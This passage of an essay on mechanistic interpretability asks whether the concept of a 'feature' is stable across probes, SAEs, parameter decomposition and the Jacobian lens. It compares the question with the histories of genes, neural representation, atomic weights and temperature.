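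A larger model might use features for both specific animals and their attributes. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of informal notes, Bushnaq imagines a language model with directions for a thousand animals. Each direction is also a combination of about fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. The part of the model that looks up facts about elephants uses the elephant direction, and the part that predicts problems for people with allergies uses furriness.

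This model has 1,050 features if features are defined by role. The activation for an elephant equals the elephant vector, and it also equals the sum of the elephant's attribute vectors, so adding all of these vectors together would give twice the activation. Bushnaq points out that researchers often assume activations are a sum over all features, but this doesn't follow from being able to read each feature linearly.

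Describing the network only in terms of attributes would make the lookup of facts about elephants a complicated interaction among fifty quantities. Any network can also be described in terms of its neurons, but that rarely makes it easier to understand. Both points count against the objection that only the attributes are real features, since a true elephant feature should combine with any attribute, including "small" and "pink". I think the example is a good reason to let features overlap, which a single dictionary that adds up to the activation cannot do.

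### A structure that predicts and affects a concept

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They leave the structure's form open, so a direction and a circle can both be features, and they do not require features to be primitives. They treat probes and SAEs as approximations, each shaped by its own assumptions.

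The definition still excludes information that a probe can read but the network never uses, such as the x + y held in the unused neuron, because it fails the causal condition. It also excludes anything outside activation space, including weights and the response vectors of centroid affinity. It is less clear about curves. The activation of a direction is a dot product, but the activation of a circle of weekdays could mean the position on the circle or the distance from its centre.

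Much depends on the word "concept", which Barez and colleagues define as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify in different contexts. The concept of a financial institution, for example, stays the same from sentence to sentence, even though a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which kind of "bank" is meant. But blue, egg and blue egg all recur from image to image, so the definition doesn't settle whether to count two properties or four objects. "Cat face, car front or cat leg" recurs too, and Elhage and colleagues faced the question in 2022 of whether it is one distinct unit. The definition can be used to test whether a vehicle matches a content, but someone still has to supply the list of contents.

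The rectangles in modular addition raise the opposite difficulty. Each neuron has a clear role in the algorithm, but altering one changes the scores of nearly all possible answers a little, so it is hard to name a concept that the neuron represents.

Barez and colleagues add that a structure that passes their test may be only one of several features for the same concept. For example, researchers can use a single direction to steer a chatbot towards or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers or in curved structures that nobody has found.

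### Units in the weights

Since 2025 some researchers have looked for a network's units in its weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods based on activations have a practical drawback. They replace parts of the network with simpler functions of a different kind, which makes it hard to relate the results to the actual weights, to edit a model predictably or to foresee how it will behave on unfamiliar data.

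Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activation with its vector V and writes that multiple of its vector U. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four requirements:

- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter for any one input.
- One can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
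- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The condition about combinations matters because two pieces may cancel each other out. If one raises a score by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as in use. An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), calls components the network's mechanisms if they meet its requirements.

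These requirements should also discourage splitting. Suppose a network uses one mechanism for both lowercase and capital letters. If that mechanism were split in half, the network would need both halves for every letter, because removing either would halve the effect. Splitting would therefore only increase the number of pieces in use.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active pieces. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many had recognizable functions. Two pieces in an attention layer, for example, together detect "it" with a linking verb such as "is". The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the latents of transcoders, which are related to SAEs but approximate a layer's computation, and they showed less splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the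 model's predictions about emotions by using the pieces to edit its weights by hand.

The decomposition is far from exact. Removing supposedly unnecessary pieces at random left the model performing only as well as the original had after 27% of its training. The most harmful removals found by a short search changed the model's predictions moderately, but those found by a search eight times as long made them useless. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but they have not settled how much it should withstand. They concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

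The method also involves choices about form. Each piece reads one direction and writes another, so researchers have to group pieces to describe anything more complicated. Some pieces in earlier decompositions seemed to do two unrelated jobs, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on pieces that are used too often, though they are not confident that it is the best choice. What counts as one unit therefore depends partly on a penalty, as it does with SAEs.

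In the analogy with a computer program, the pieces are more like instructions than variables, so they do not replace features in activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) argues that earlier methods do not connect the pieces to the features they act on, and proposes decomposing weights and activations together. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data.

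In deep learning theory, "feature learning" instead means the process by which a network's neurons come to align with useful directions during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way.

### What a shared role leaves open

Definitions by role explain why the word "feature" can cover directions, circles and variables in an algorithm. All of them can carry information that later parts of a network use. A network may use different forms for different purposes, so finding that it represents weekdays as a circle is no argument against it representing sentiment as a direction.

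Defining features by their shared role does not determine how many there are. Locks may use pins, magnets or codes, but people can still count them because they are separate objects. Activations are not divided up this way, so a researcher has to specify the inputs, the later computation and the purpose of the description before deciding whether they represent two properties or four objects. Two researchers with different purposes can then list different features without either being wrong.

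The definitions also conflict. A rectangle in modular addition is a good candidate for a primitive but a doubtful representation of a concept. A direction that steers refusal can meet the definition of Barez and colleagues without being a primitive. For now, "feature" defined by role is mostly a name for what the rival forms have in common. Dufay's theory of two electricities did more, because it explained why his earlier rule held and where it failed. A comparable account of features would have to predict when a network uses a direction, a circle or some other form, and none of these definitions does.

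## Whether "feature" passes the tests of a stable concept

A concept can be stable without a good definition. Physicists agreed that there were two electricities long before they agreed on what electricity was. The four tests therefore concern how researchers use a concept: whether they frame questions with it without revising it, state results without describing the set-up, classify cases the same way when they work independently, and keep the concept when they change instruments.

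### Use without revision

Many researchers treat the concept as ready for use. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They found 16 by the end of 2023, 165 by the end of 2024 and 612 by December 2025, so nearly three quarters appeared in 2025. The count is rough because the three oldest papers use the phrase for something else, such as the idea that people picture numbers along a line, and the search misses anyone who studied linear structure under another name. But it shows how quickly a wording from 2022 became a common starting point.

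Researchers also ask questions that presuppose features, such as how many a layer can store, or how often two things must appear together in the training data before a linear formula connects them. In Steinle's account, researchers presuppose a stabilized concept in this way.

Frequent use of the hypothesis does not show that anyone has checked it. Lee and colleagues classified papers by what they do with the hypothesis, with some papers in several groups. In 38 papers, researchers assume it to justify a linear method such as a probe, an SAE or a steering vector, and in five they use it as a premise for a theory. Eleven papers offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples, four give theoretical arguments for the hypothesis, seven discuss its limits, two test it statistically and only one investigates when it holds. The researchers in the largest group do not all accept the hypothesis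 uncritically, since they include Sutter and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could justify allowing only linear maps.

A paper that assumes the hypothesis adds to the number of papers that rely on it but provides no evidence for it. Lee and colleagues point out that if the hypothesis is false for some model and feature, the observations in such a paper still stand, but the reason for choosing a linear method becomes weaker. Researchers may also overlook a better method. In 2021, for example, White and others recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones. Franklin's contemporaries also took the two electricities for granted, but anyone who doubted them could test the idea by electrifying a silk thread.

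Other researchers are still revising the concept. Olah widened his definition in 2024 to include circles. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues listed four things that interpretability researchers call features: individual neurons, linear directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and the components of a circuit, meaning the part of a network that causes some behaviour. They consider dictionary entries the dominant usage. Researchers in the neighbouring field of causal representation learning instead start from the hidden factors that generated the data and ask under what conditions they could recover them. Joshi and colleagues think the ambiguity reflects "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis".

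Surveys, where one would expect to find a settled definition, define "feature" in different ways. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as interpretable properties encoded in neurons, and a few sentences later as directions in activation space. They then describe a circuit as features linked by weights, but in their formal definition the linked items are neurons. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Naseem also calls a feature "polysemantic" when several neurons represent it together, whereas most researchers use the word for a neuron that responds to several things. Lee and colleagues use "feature" for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network.

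Three hard cases show how far these definitions differ: the circle of weekdays, the neuron that holds x + y in a small adding network but has no effect on the output, and a direction that affects the output but that nobody can interpret.

| Source | What a feature is | Is the weekday circle one feature? | Does the unused x + y count? | Does the uninterpretable direction count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
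| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | An interpretable property encoded in neurons; formally, a direction | Yes by the first definition, no by the second | Yes | No by the first definition, yes by the second |
| Naseem | A direction that corresponds to an interpretable concept | No | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | A concept or relation in the input that researchers measure or manipulate | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
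| Joshi and colleagues | Any subspace, possibly after a learned change of coordinates | Yes, as a plane | Yes | Yes |
| Barez and colleagues | A geometric structure that predicts a concept and affects its expression | Yes | No | Unclear |

No two of the five definitions give the same three answers, so the disagreement extends to the cases themselves.

### Results without the set-up

"Vision models have curve detectors" is probably the most portable result about features, because one can state it without naming a layer, a set of images or a method. "Language models represent the days of the week in a circle" is nearly as portable. But to add that the models calculate with the circle, one has to say which models, since GPT-2 has the circle but cannot do the arithmetic.

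Having to name the model when describing a feature is not a serious weakness. Dufay also had to name the materials in his results, and his rule that like repels like then applies to any apparatus. A list of which models have which features would be similarly useful if its entries held for any reasonable choice of layer, dataset and tool.

Claims about features usually depend on the layer and the dataset, so Lee and colleagues have good reasons for including both in every claim. Agarwal and others, whom they cite, studied refusal, sycophancy and four other behaviours, and found that probes and steering worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. By contrast, most of the non-linear representations in Lee and colleagues' survey come from the last layer. "This model represents refusal linearly" may therefore be true at one layer and false at another. Specifying the layer can still be too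 vague, because many recent probes combine the activations of several tokens.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes as its first principle that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. For instance, when researchers swap activations between two runs, the result can depend on how they corrupt the input and which score they use to measure the effect. Claims about SAE latents also need to include the dictionary size, as the San Francisco latents showed.

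Ampère could leave out the compass points because he had a rule for which aspects of the arrangement mattered. The nearest equivalent for features is Merullo and colleagues' finding that linear formulas tend to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together. This replaces a list of which relations work and which don't with one measurable quantity. But it covers only one kind of feature, and nobody has a similar rule for predicting the right layer.

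### Agreement between researchers

Researchers agree more about what they have measured than about what to call it. Several groups have found the weekday circle, and they largely agree on where its seven points lie. But Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, while Olah and Engels and colleagues consider it linear in the sense that matters. More measurements of the circle would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what "linear" and "feature" should mean.

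The separability and mixture scores that Engels and colleagues proposed could be used to test whether a circle is one feature or several, much as Dufay used a silk thread to test which kind of electricity a body had. But without an agreed cutoff, two researchers could compute identical scores and still reach opposite conclusions.

SAEs give more agreement, at least on common latents, which tend to reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed. But two SAEs with different seeds are the same method run twice, so comparing them tests how reliable the method is rather than whether independent researchers would classify cases the same way.

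Individual latents may also be the wrong things to compare. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and others that individual SAE features can vary between training runs while the subspaces they occupy recur. If that is generally true, researchers could agree on the subspace and treat the list of latents as one of several ways to divide it. This would fit the definition that Joshi and colleagues prefer, but it would also make agreement less informative, since a subspace has no meaning of its own.

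Labels that language models write for latents cannot reliably supply the missing meaning. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and others that such labels can score highly even on random structure. Two teams using the same labelling procedure might therefore agree on a label for something the network never learned.

Shared training and authorship weaken the evidence further. Olah, for example, is an author of "Zoom In", "Toy Models of Superposition" and the 2024 revision. These three influential texts use the word in related ways partly because one researcher has used it consistently.

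### A change of instrument

Different methods have already found the same representation in a few cases. Engels and colleagues found the circle for days of the week with both an SAE and a trained probe, and Gurnee and colleagues found the curve for character counts with probes, averages and latents. But the probe and the latent for words that start with S gave different results for "short".

In July 2026 Anthropic published a new method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for representations that the model is ready to put into words. For a given layer, it works as follows:

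1. The researcher calculates how a very small change to the activation h at one token would change the final layer's activation there and at later tokens. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
2. The researcher averages these matrices over many token positions in a thousand texts, which gives a single matrix J.
3. The researcher multiplies J by W_U, the matrix that converts the final layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens. Each row of W_U J is a direction for one token in the vocabulary.

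Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a small change raises the score of "Spanish" by 2 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero and the lens shows no effect. Only a general tendency to say the word, now or later, remains.

The method keeps much of the earlier notion of a feature. The researchers still describe an activation as a sum of linear features, few of which are active at once. They define the "J-space" as the set of all sums of a small number of the lens's directions, with no negative weights. An SAE rebuilds an activation in a very similar way.

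Each of the lens's directions gets its meaning from a particular token from the start, whereas researchers have to label an SAE's entries after training. This makes concepts that need several tokens harder for the lens to capture, although the paper on the lens describes extensions for some of them.

They also no longer aim to find one complete dictionary. The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so many different combinations of the lens's directions can produce the same activation. The researchers call their limit on how many directions to combine "somewhat arbitrary", and they find that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an invited response by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, puts the J-space's share at less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

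The lens cannot independently confirm that features are directions. One can calculate derivatives for practically any neural network, so the method would return a direction for "Spanish" even if the network did not represent Spanish linearly. The lens provides better evidence for sparsity. The calculation does not favour sparse activity, yet the researchers observed that relatively few directions were strongly active at a time, which agrees with an assumption built into SAE training.

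Interventions show what the directions do. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced Claude's J-space representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage. Claude then answered that the passage was in French, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

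The model must therefore have another representation of Spanish, which guides its writing. "The Spanish feature" could refer to either one, and somebody who found only the first might wrongly expect it to control the writing too. Wattenberg and Viégas had imagined a case like this for toxic language, and the experiment suggests that such cases occur in a large commercial model.

The lens also misses things that other instruments detect. Dehaene and colleagues report that the number of characters in a line normally stays out of the J-space, and enters it only if a task requires the model to access that number. This need not count against the counting curve, because different instruments may detect different properties. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. But any disagreement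 between two instruments can be explained this way, so it rarely refutes a claim about a feature.

Even the number of active concepts depends on what one counts. The researchers first estimated that the J-space could hold about 25 concepts at once. Dehaene and colleagues suspected that the method inflated this figure, because several tokens may describe one object or scene. Later analyses found only about six coherent ideas in total, usually one or two per layer.

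The lens seems to work for other researchers too. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. This supports the experiments, but it does not settle which of the model's representations should be called features.

### Can a field inherit a stable concept?

Lee Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that interpretability researchers had most of the concept of a feature from the start, whereas the tests so far have been based on the assumption that they are making it for themselves. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term "pre-paradigmatic" describes a field that does not yet share theories, methods and standards. In Sharkey's view, interpretability was never pre-paradigmatic, because it inherited nearly all of these from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study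 of the mind through neural networks.

Interpretability closely parallels connectionism and neuroscience. Connectionists already held that networks represent things, that a representation can extend over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap by addition. Sharkey cites 1990 work by Smolensky for the last of these ideas. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959. Interpretability researchers also disable parts of a network, as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. The two fields even have similar standards for a worthwhile result. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported one for Donald Trump.

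Sharkey's history of the field suggests that "feature" did not arrive as a finished concept. He divides the field's work into two waves and thinks that polysemantic neurons caused a crisis in the first, although neuroscientists had observed neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998. The second wave, built on superposition and SAEs, entered a crisis in 2025. The first unsolved problem he lists for it is the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and he believes many of the field's other conceptual problems follow from this.

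Sharkey then proposes a new definition of features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms", where mechanisms are the pieces that parameter decomposition finds in a network's weights. So he revises the field's central concept while arguing that the field has a paradigm. The two are compatible because a paradigm in his sense also includes methods and standards, which researchers can share while disagreeing about what a feature is.

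In a reply to the post, Adam Shai doubted that the new definition was much of an advance. He replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition" in Sharkey's passage, and the case for defining features by mechanisms stayed the same. He also suspected that people who call features the fundamental units of networks often mean representations or SAE latents, and tacitly require that these matter to the computation. Sharkey answered that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, but that he expected it to reduce confusion about words such as "feature".

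Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what to call a field without any remotely satisfactory paradigm, if not "pre-paradigmatic". The question shows that much of the dispute is about what the term means. Sharkey concedes in the post that the answer depends on which larger field one has in mind, and that interpretability may well be pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning.

The history of electricity shows more clearly that inherited concepts are not always stable. Dufay and Ampère both had to form new concepts when inherited ones failed to describe what they saw. Whether an inherited concept is stable depends on how well it fits new cases, and polysemantic neurons, absorbed latents and circles have each led researchers to change what they mean by "feature".

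Neuroscience had not settled on a basic unit either. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists first explained perception by single cells that respond to faces, then by the joint activity of many cells, and then by how that activity changes over time. They advise researchers to treat the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis. Interpretability researchers seem to have inherited from neuroscience a good vocabulary for asking what the units of a network are, and several incompatible answers to that question.

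### Verdicts

The grades differ depending on whether one considers a single method or the whole field.

| Test | Within one method | Across the field |
|---|---|---|
| Use without revision | Good. SAE researchers dispute what latents represent, but rarely what a latent is. | Poor. Researchers share the word but still revise its definition. |
| Results without the set-up | Poor. Claims about latents need the dictionary's size and sparsity, and claims about probes need the layer and the data. | Poor, with a few exceptions such as curve detectors. |
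| Agreement between researchers | Fair. Common latents recur, but rare ones often depend on the seed. | Fair on measurements, poor on how to classify them. |
| Change of instrument | Fair. Many latents survive a change of dictionary size, but many do not. | Fair for a few well-studied cases such as weekdays, unknown for most others. |

The stable concept is "latent" rather than "feature". A latent is whatever a particular training procedure produces, so researchers can identify one without deciding what a network's real units are. "Probe direction" and "J-lens vector" are also stable because each is tied to its own procedure. Problems arise when someone uses "feature" to apply a result from one procedure to another.

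In the study of electricity, Ampère's and Faraday's camps each had their own concepts and mostly kept to them. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, often use several methods in one paper, and the meaning of "feature" can change between the probe and the SAE. The narrower terms would prevent some of this confusion, but researchers still would not know whether a latent and a probe correspond to the same thing.

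The idea that an activation is a sum of contributions from different features comes closest to being stable across methods. Probes, SAEs, Olah's wider definition and the Jacobian lens all share it, even where they differ on the shape, number or meaning of those contributions. It deserves at most a fair grade for stability, because each of these methods assumes addition or works best where it holds. The magnitude code in small recurrent networks also suggests that addition alone is not enough, since its activations are sums too, but linear probes fail to read them.

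## Whether a science can mature without a settled central concept

If researchers have not settled what a feature is, perhaps they should not be building theories about features yet. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. A field's exploratory phase ends when its central concepts stabilize.
2. The concept of a feature has not stabilized.
3. Until the exploratory phase ends, theory-driven work is premature.
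4. So theory-driven work on features is premature.

Theoretical work on features includes theorems on how many features a layer can store, and the atomic theory of features, an attempt to settle what a feature is with a postulate.

Steinle does not draw this conclusion. His history of electricity supports the first premise for that field. He also argues that testing a hypothesis requires a reliable language for stating it, which gives some support to the third. The second premise is fair for interpretability as a whole, though not for narrower terms such as "latent". Judging the first and third requires looking at other sciences.

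### Genes

Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose laboratory mapped genes on the chromosomes of fruit flies, said in his Nobel address that geneticists did not agree on what genes are. He added that it made no difference to their experiments whether a gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, explain that geneticists of the time used genes mainly to predict offspring's traits from their parents' traits. Suppose two flies each carry one normal and one mutant version of a gene, and the mutation shows only in flies with two mutant versions. Geneticists could predict that about a quarter of the offspring would show the mutation without knowing what genes are made of.

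Genetics was driven by theory long before anyone knew what a gene was. Geneticists mostly took the theory of the gene for granted and worked out what else had to be true for it to fit the results of their crosses. In 1918 R. A. Fisher extended the theory to continuously varying traits such as height by treating them as the result of many genes with equal effects, although nobody had identified these genes.

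Morgan's genetics still fits the first premise, because geneticists agreed on how to use genes to make predictions. The next decades fit it less well. Geneticists had a standard test for whether two mutations affect the same gene. An organism that inherits one mutation from each parent looks normal if the mutations are in different genes, because it also inherits a normal copy of each gene. If they are in the same gene, it has no normal copy and looks mutant. The test assumes that chromosomes exchange only whole genes. In the late 1950s Seymour Benzer, working with viruses that infect bacteria, systematically detected exchanges within a gene. The units of mutation, exchange and function therefore differed, and he proposed replacing "gene" with "muton", "recon" and "cistron".

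Biologists kept the word "gene" and applied it to the cistron. They could do so because the new chemical model of DNA explained Benzer's results. A single nucleotide, the smallest building block of DNA, can mutate or be exchanged, while a cistron is a series of nucleotides from which the cell makes one product. Theory had helped give "gene" one clear meaning for a while.

Later discoveries undid the idea that a gene is one stretch of DNA that codes for one product. A cell can cut and rejoin the copy of one stretch of DNA to make different products. It can also join copies of neighbouring genes, or edit a copy so that the product's sequence appears nowhere in the DNA. Griffiths and Stotz distinguish three concepts of the gene that now coexist. An instrumental gene is whatever behaves as a unit in a model of inheritance. A nominal gene is a DNA sequence that biologists list as a gene because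 it resembles the classic examples. A postgenomic gene is a collection of DNA elements that a cell uses as a template for some product, even if biologists could draw its boundaries in several ways.

The instrumental and nominal concepts of the gene classify some cases differently. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that regulates genes thousands of nucleotides away. Organisms inherit it and natural selection acts on it, so it can be an instrumental gene, but it is not a nominal one. A report of a "gene for" a psychiatric disorder can therefore be correct even if no nominal gene lies at the reported location. Some biologists have concluded that estimating the number of genes in the genome is misguided, and that estimating the number of transcripts (the RNA copies a cell makes) would be more useful.

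For *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004) gave a questionnaire to biological scientists at the University of Sydney. They wanted to test claims by philosophers and historians that biologists in different fields think of genes differently and that these differences influence research. The answers, all from one university, gave tentative support to some of these claims. In a companion paper, *Genes*, Stotz and Griffiths write that they want to map the variation in the concept and explore its causes and effects, rather than arrive at a correct definition.

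The history of genetics is stronger evidence than the survey. Biologists made theoretical progress while the meaning of "gene" was changing and after it had split. But nominal genes gave them a shared reference. Two biologists can use the name *sonic hedgehog* for the same DNA sequence, even if they disagree about what makes it a gene, and another laboratory can sequence it again. Interpretability researchers can likewise refer to a numbered latent in a public SAE, but its identity depends on a particular training run, so a laboratory that trains a new SAE may not find the same latent.

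### Representation in the brain sciences

"Representation" is a closer parallel to "feature" than "gene" is, because it also concerns what parts of a network stand for. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) surveyed researchers who use the word. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, it analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. A very large majority in each group said cognition involves representations.

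The participants read about fictional experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures of faces or houses. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three descriptions implied that the response stands for something ("represents", "is about" and "identifies"), two were causal ("responds to" and "processes"), and the sixth was "carries information". Favela and Machery varied the experiments to see which properties affected the ratings.

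| The experiment described | Effect on whether scientists called the response a representation |
|---|---|
| Either a single neuron or a whole brain area responds to faces | Very little |
| An area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; the difference among neuroscientists was not significant |
| An area responds to faces, with or without evidence that a larger network uses the response | None found |
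| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal descriptions and "carries information", but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed with "represents". Their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is probably imprecise. They add that it may not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which can indicate a fire but cannot misrepresent one.

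Favela and Machery recognize that participants may not have chosen "represents" because they thought the response was not a representation, but they consider uncertainty more likely. That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the answers. A geologist told only that a rock is grey may neither agree nor disagree that it is volcanic, even with a precise concept of volcanic rock. The experiment on use by a larger network bears directly on "feature", because Barez and colleagues require a feature to affect the expression of a concept. If neuroscientists do not require anything similar, borrowing their vocabulary will not settle whether an unused x + y counts as a feature.

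Favela and Machery have changed their minds about what to do with the concept of representation. In their preprint, they argued that scientists should reform or eliminate it. The published paper calls for more precision but is neutral between these options. In a *Precis* of the study, Favela and Machery (2024) wrote that both would probably fail. Philosophers who proposed a reform would have little influence on scientists, who show little interest in clarifying the concept, and elimination would have to overcome its widespread use. When they appeared on a podcast by The Transmitter (2025), the host described a follow-up in which they argue that it may be fine to use the word in slightly different ways. In *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer reports their reasoning that if the word probably refers to nothing real, imprecision does no harm and encourages comparisons between fields.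 He calls this "a sad fate" for such an important concept.

Others question whether such surveys can show that a concept needs changing. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the study, points out that scientists use concepts for more than categorizing things. Researchers who model disinformation as a virus, for example, use the concept to borrow models from epidemiology, without believing that disinformation contains DNA or RNA. Asking them whether a rumour is a virus would not reveal that use. *Experimental philosophy of science*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, extends this criticism to the surveys on genes. Concepts can also direct attention, suggest questions and help laboratories understand one another. The paper recommends giving scientists different concepts for the same task and measuring how their work changes. It cites a 2010 experiment by Tania Lombrozo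 in which people who read a description of a simple system in terms of functions assigned causes differently from people who read one in terms of mechanisms.

One could test "feature" in a similar way. Two groups of researchers would study the same network, one looking for latents and the other for manifolds, and then predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. Comparing their predictions would help show how much their disagreement about the concept hinders their work. A poll about whether the weekday circle is a feature would only show how much they disagree.

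Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, thought that the lack of a definition of neural representation had not hindered research, for instance on place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Favela and Machery give an example where it may have hindered research. Brain scans sometimes show activity in areas for movement and perception when people use concepts. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concepts, while critics say it merely accompanies the representation. Further scans are unlikely to resolve this disagreement unless both sides say what would make the activity a representation.

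### Atomic weights

In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists could measure how much of each element a compound contained, but disagreed about what an atom of each element weighed. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a molecule of water has one atom of each, as John Dalton assumed, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. Chemists could not settle the question by weighing more accurately, and many preferred to work with combining weights, called equivalents, which did not require them to count atoms.

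More than a hundred chemists met in Karlsruhe in September 1860 to clear up confusion about how to distinguish atoms, molecules and equivalents, but they left without a binding agreement on atomic weights. Near the end, participants received copies of a pamphlet by Stanislao Cannizzaro, which set out a method for finding atomic weights. The method relied on Amedeo Avogadro's 1811 hypothesis that equal volumes of gases at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. A gas 8 times as dense as hydrogen therefore has molecules 8 times as heavy. Reactions between gases showed that a hydrogen molecule contains two atoms, so a molecule of the denser gas weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom. The atomic weight of carbon follows from comparing several of its compounds.

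| Gas | Weight of a molecule | Share of carbon by weight | Weight of carbon per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 16 | 75% | 12 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 43% | 12 |
| Carbon dioxide | 44 | 27% | 12 |
| Ethylene | 28 | 86% | 24 |

The smallest amount of carbon in any molecule is 12, and all other amounts are multiples of 12, so 12 is the natural choice for carbon's atomic weight. Chemists who used equivalents had given carbon a value of 6. Lothar Meyer and Dmitri Mendeleev both attended the congress, and each later arranged the elements by weights of this kind.

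Under the third premise, chemists should not have theorized about atoms until they had agreed on atomic weights. But they needed a theory of gases, Avogadro's hypothesis, to reach that agreement, and they took almost fifty years to accept it. An early theory can mislead people before it helps them, as this one did when Jean-Baptiste Dumas used gas densities in the 1820s and 1830s. His results for mercury and sulphur conflicted with those from other methods, because the vapours of these elements do not consist of two-atom molecules the way hydrogen does.

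### Temperature

The history of temperature shows how researchers can improve a concept without starting from a sound version of it. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes a problem early thermometer makers faced. A mercury thermometer measures temperature correctly only if mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Checking this requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. Choosing another liquid does not help. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree in melting ice and boiling water disagree in between.

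In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tried to choose a thermometer without relying on any theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, because different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers did much better, even when he filled them with air of different densities. Training SAEs with different random seeds and comparing their latents is a similar test, and many rare latents fail it. But agreement does not prove that an instrument is right, because all air thermometers could share the same error.

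William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition that did not depend on any particular substance. It came from the theory of heat engines. An ideal engine takes in heat Q₁ at a higher temperature T₁ and gives up heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂. In its final form, his definition sets

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

For an ideal engine working between boiling water and melting ice, the ratio is about 1.366. If the two are 100 degrees apart, ice melts at 100 / 0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson and James Joule used the theory to calculate that air thermometers depart only slightly from the new scale.

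Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start with an imperfect standard, use it to develop a better one, and then correct the first. Thomson needed existing measurements and relied on data that Regnault had taken with ordinary thermometers. But he did not wait for physicists to agree on what temperature was, and his theory helped produce that agreement.

### Caloric

Chemists and physicists around 1800 widely accepted that heat is a weightless fluid, which they called caloric. Antoine Lavoisier listed it among the elements in 1789. Researchers used the concept to ask questions they could answer, such as how much caloric warms a gram of iron by one degree or melts a gram of ice. The answers did not depend on who made the measurement, and the concept would have done well on most of the four tests for stability.

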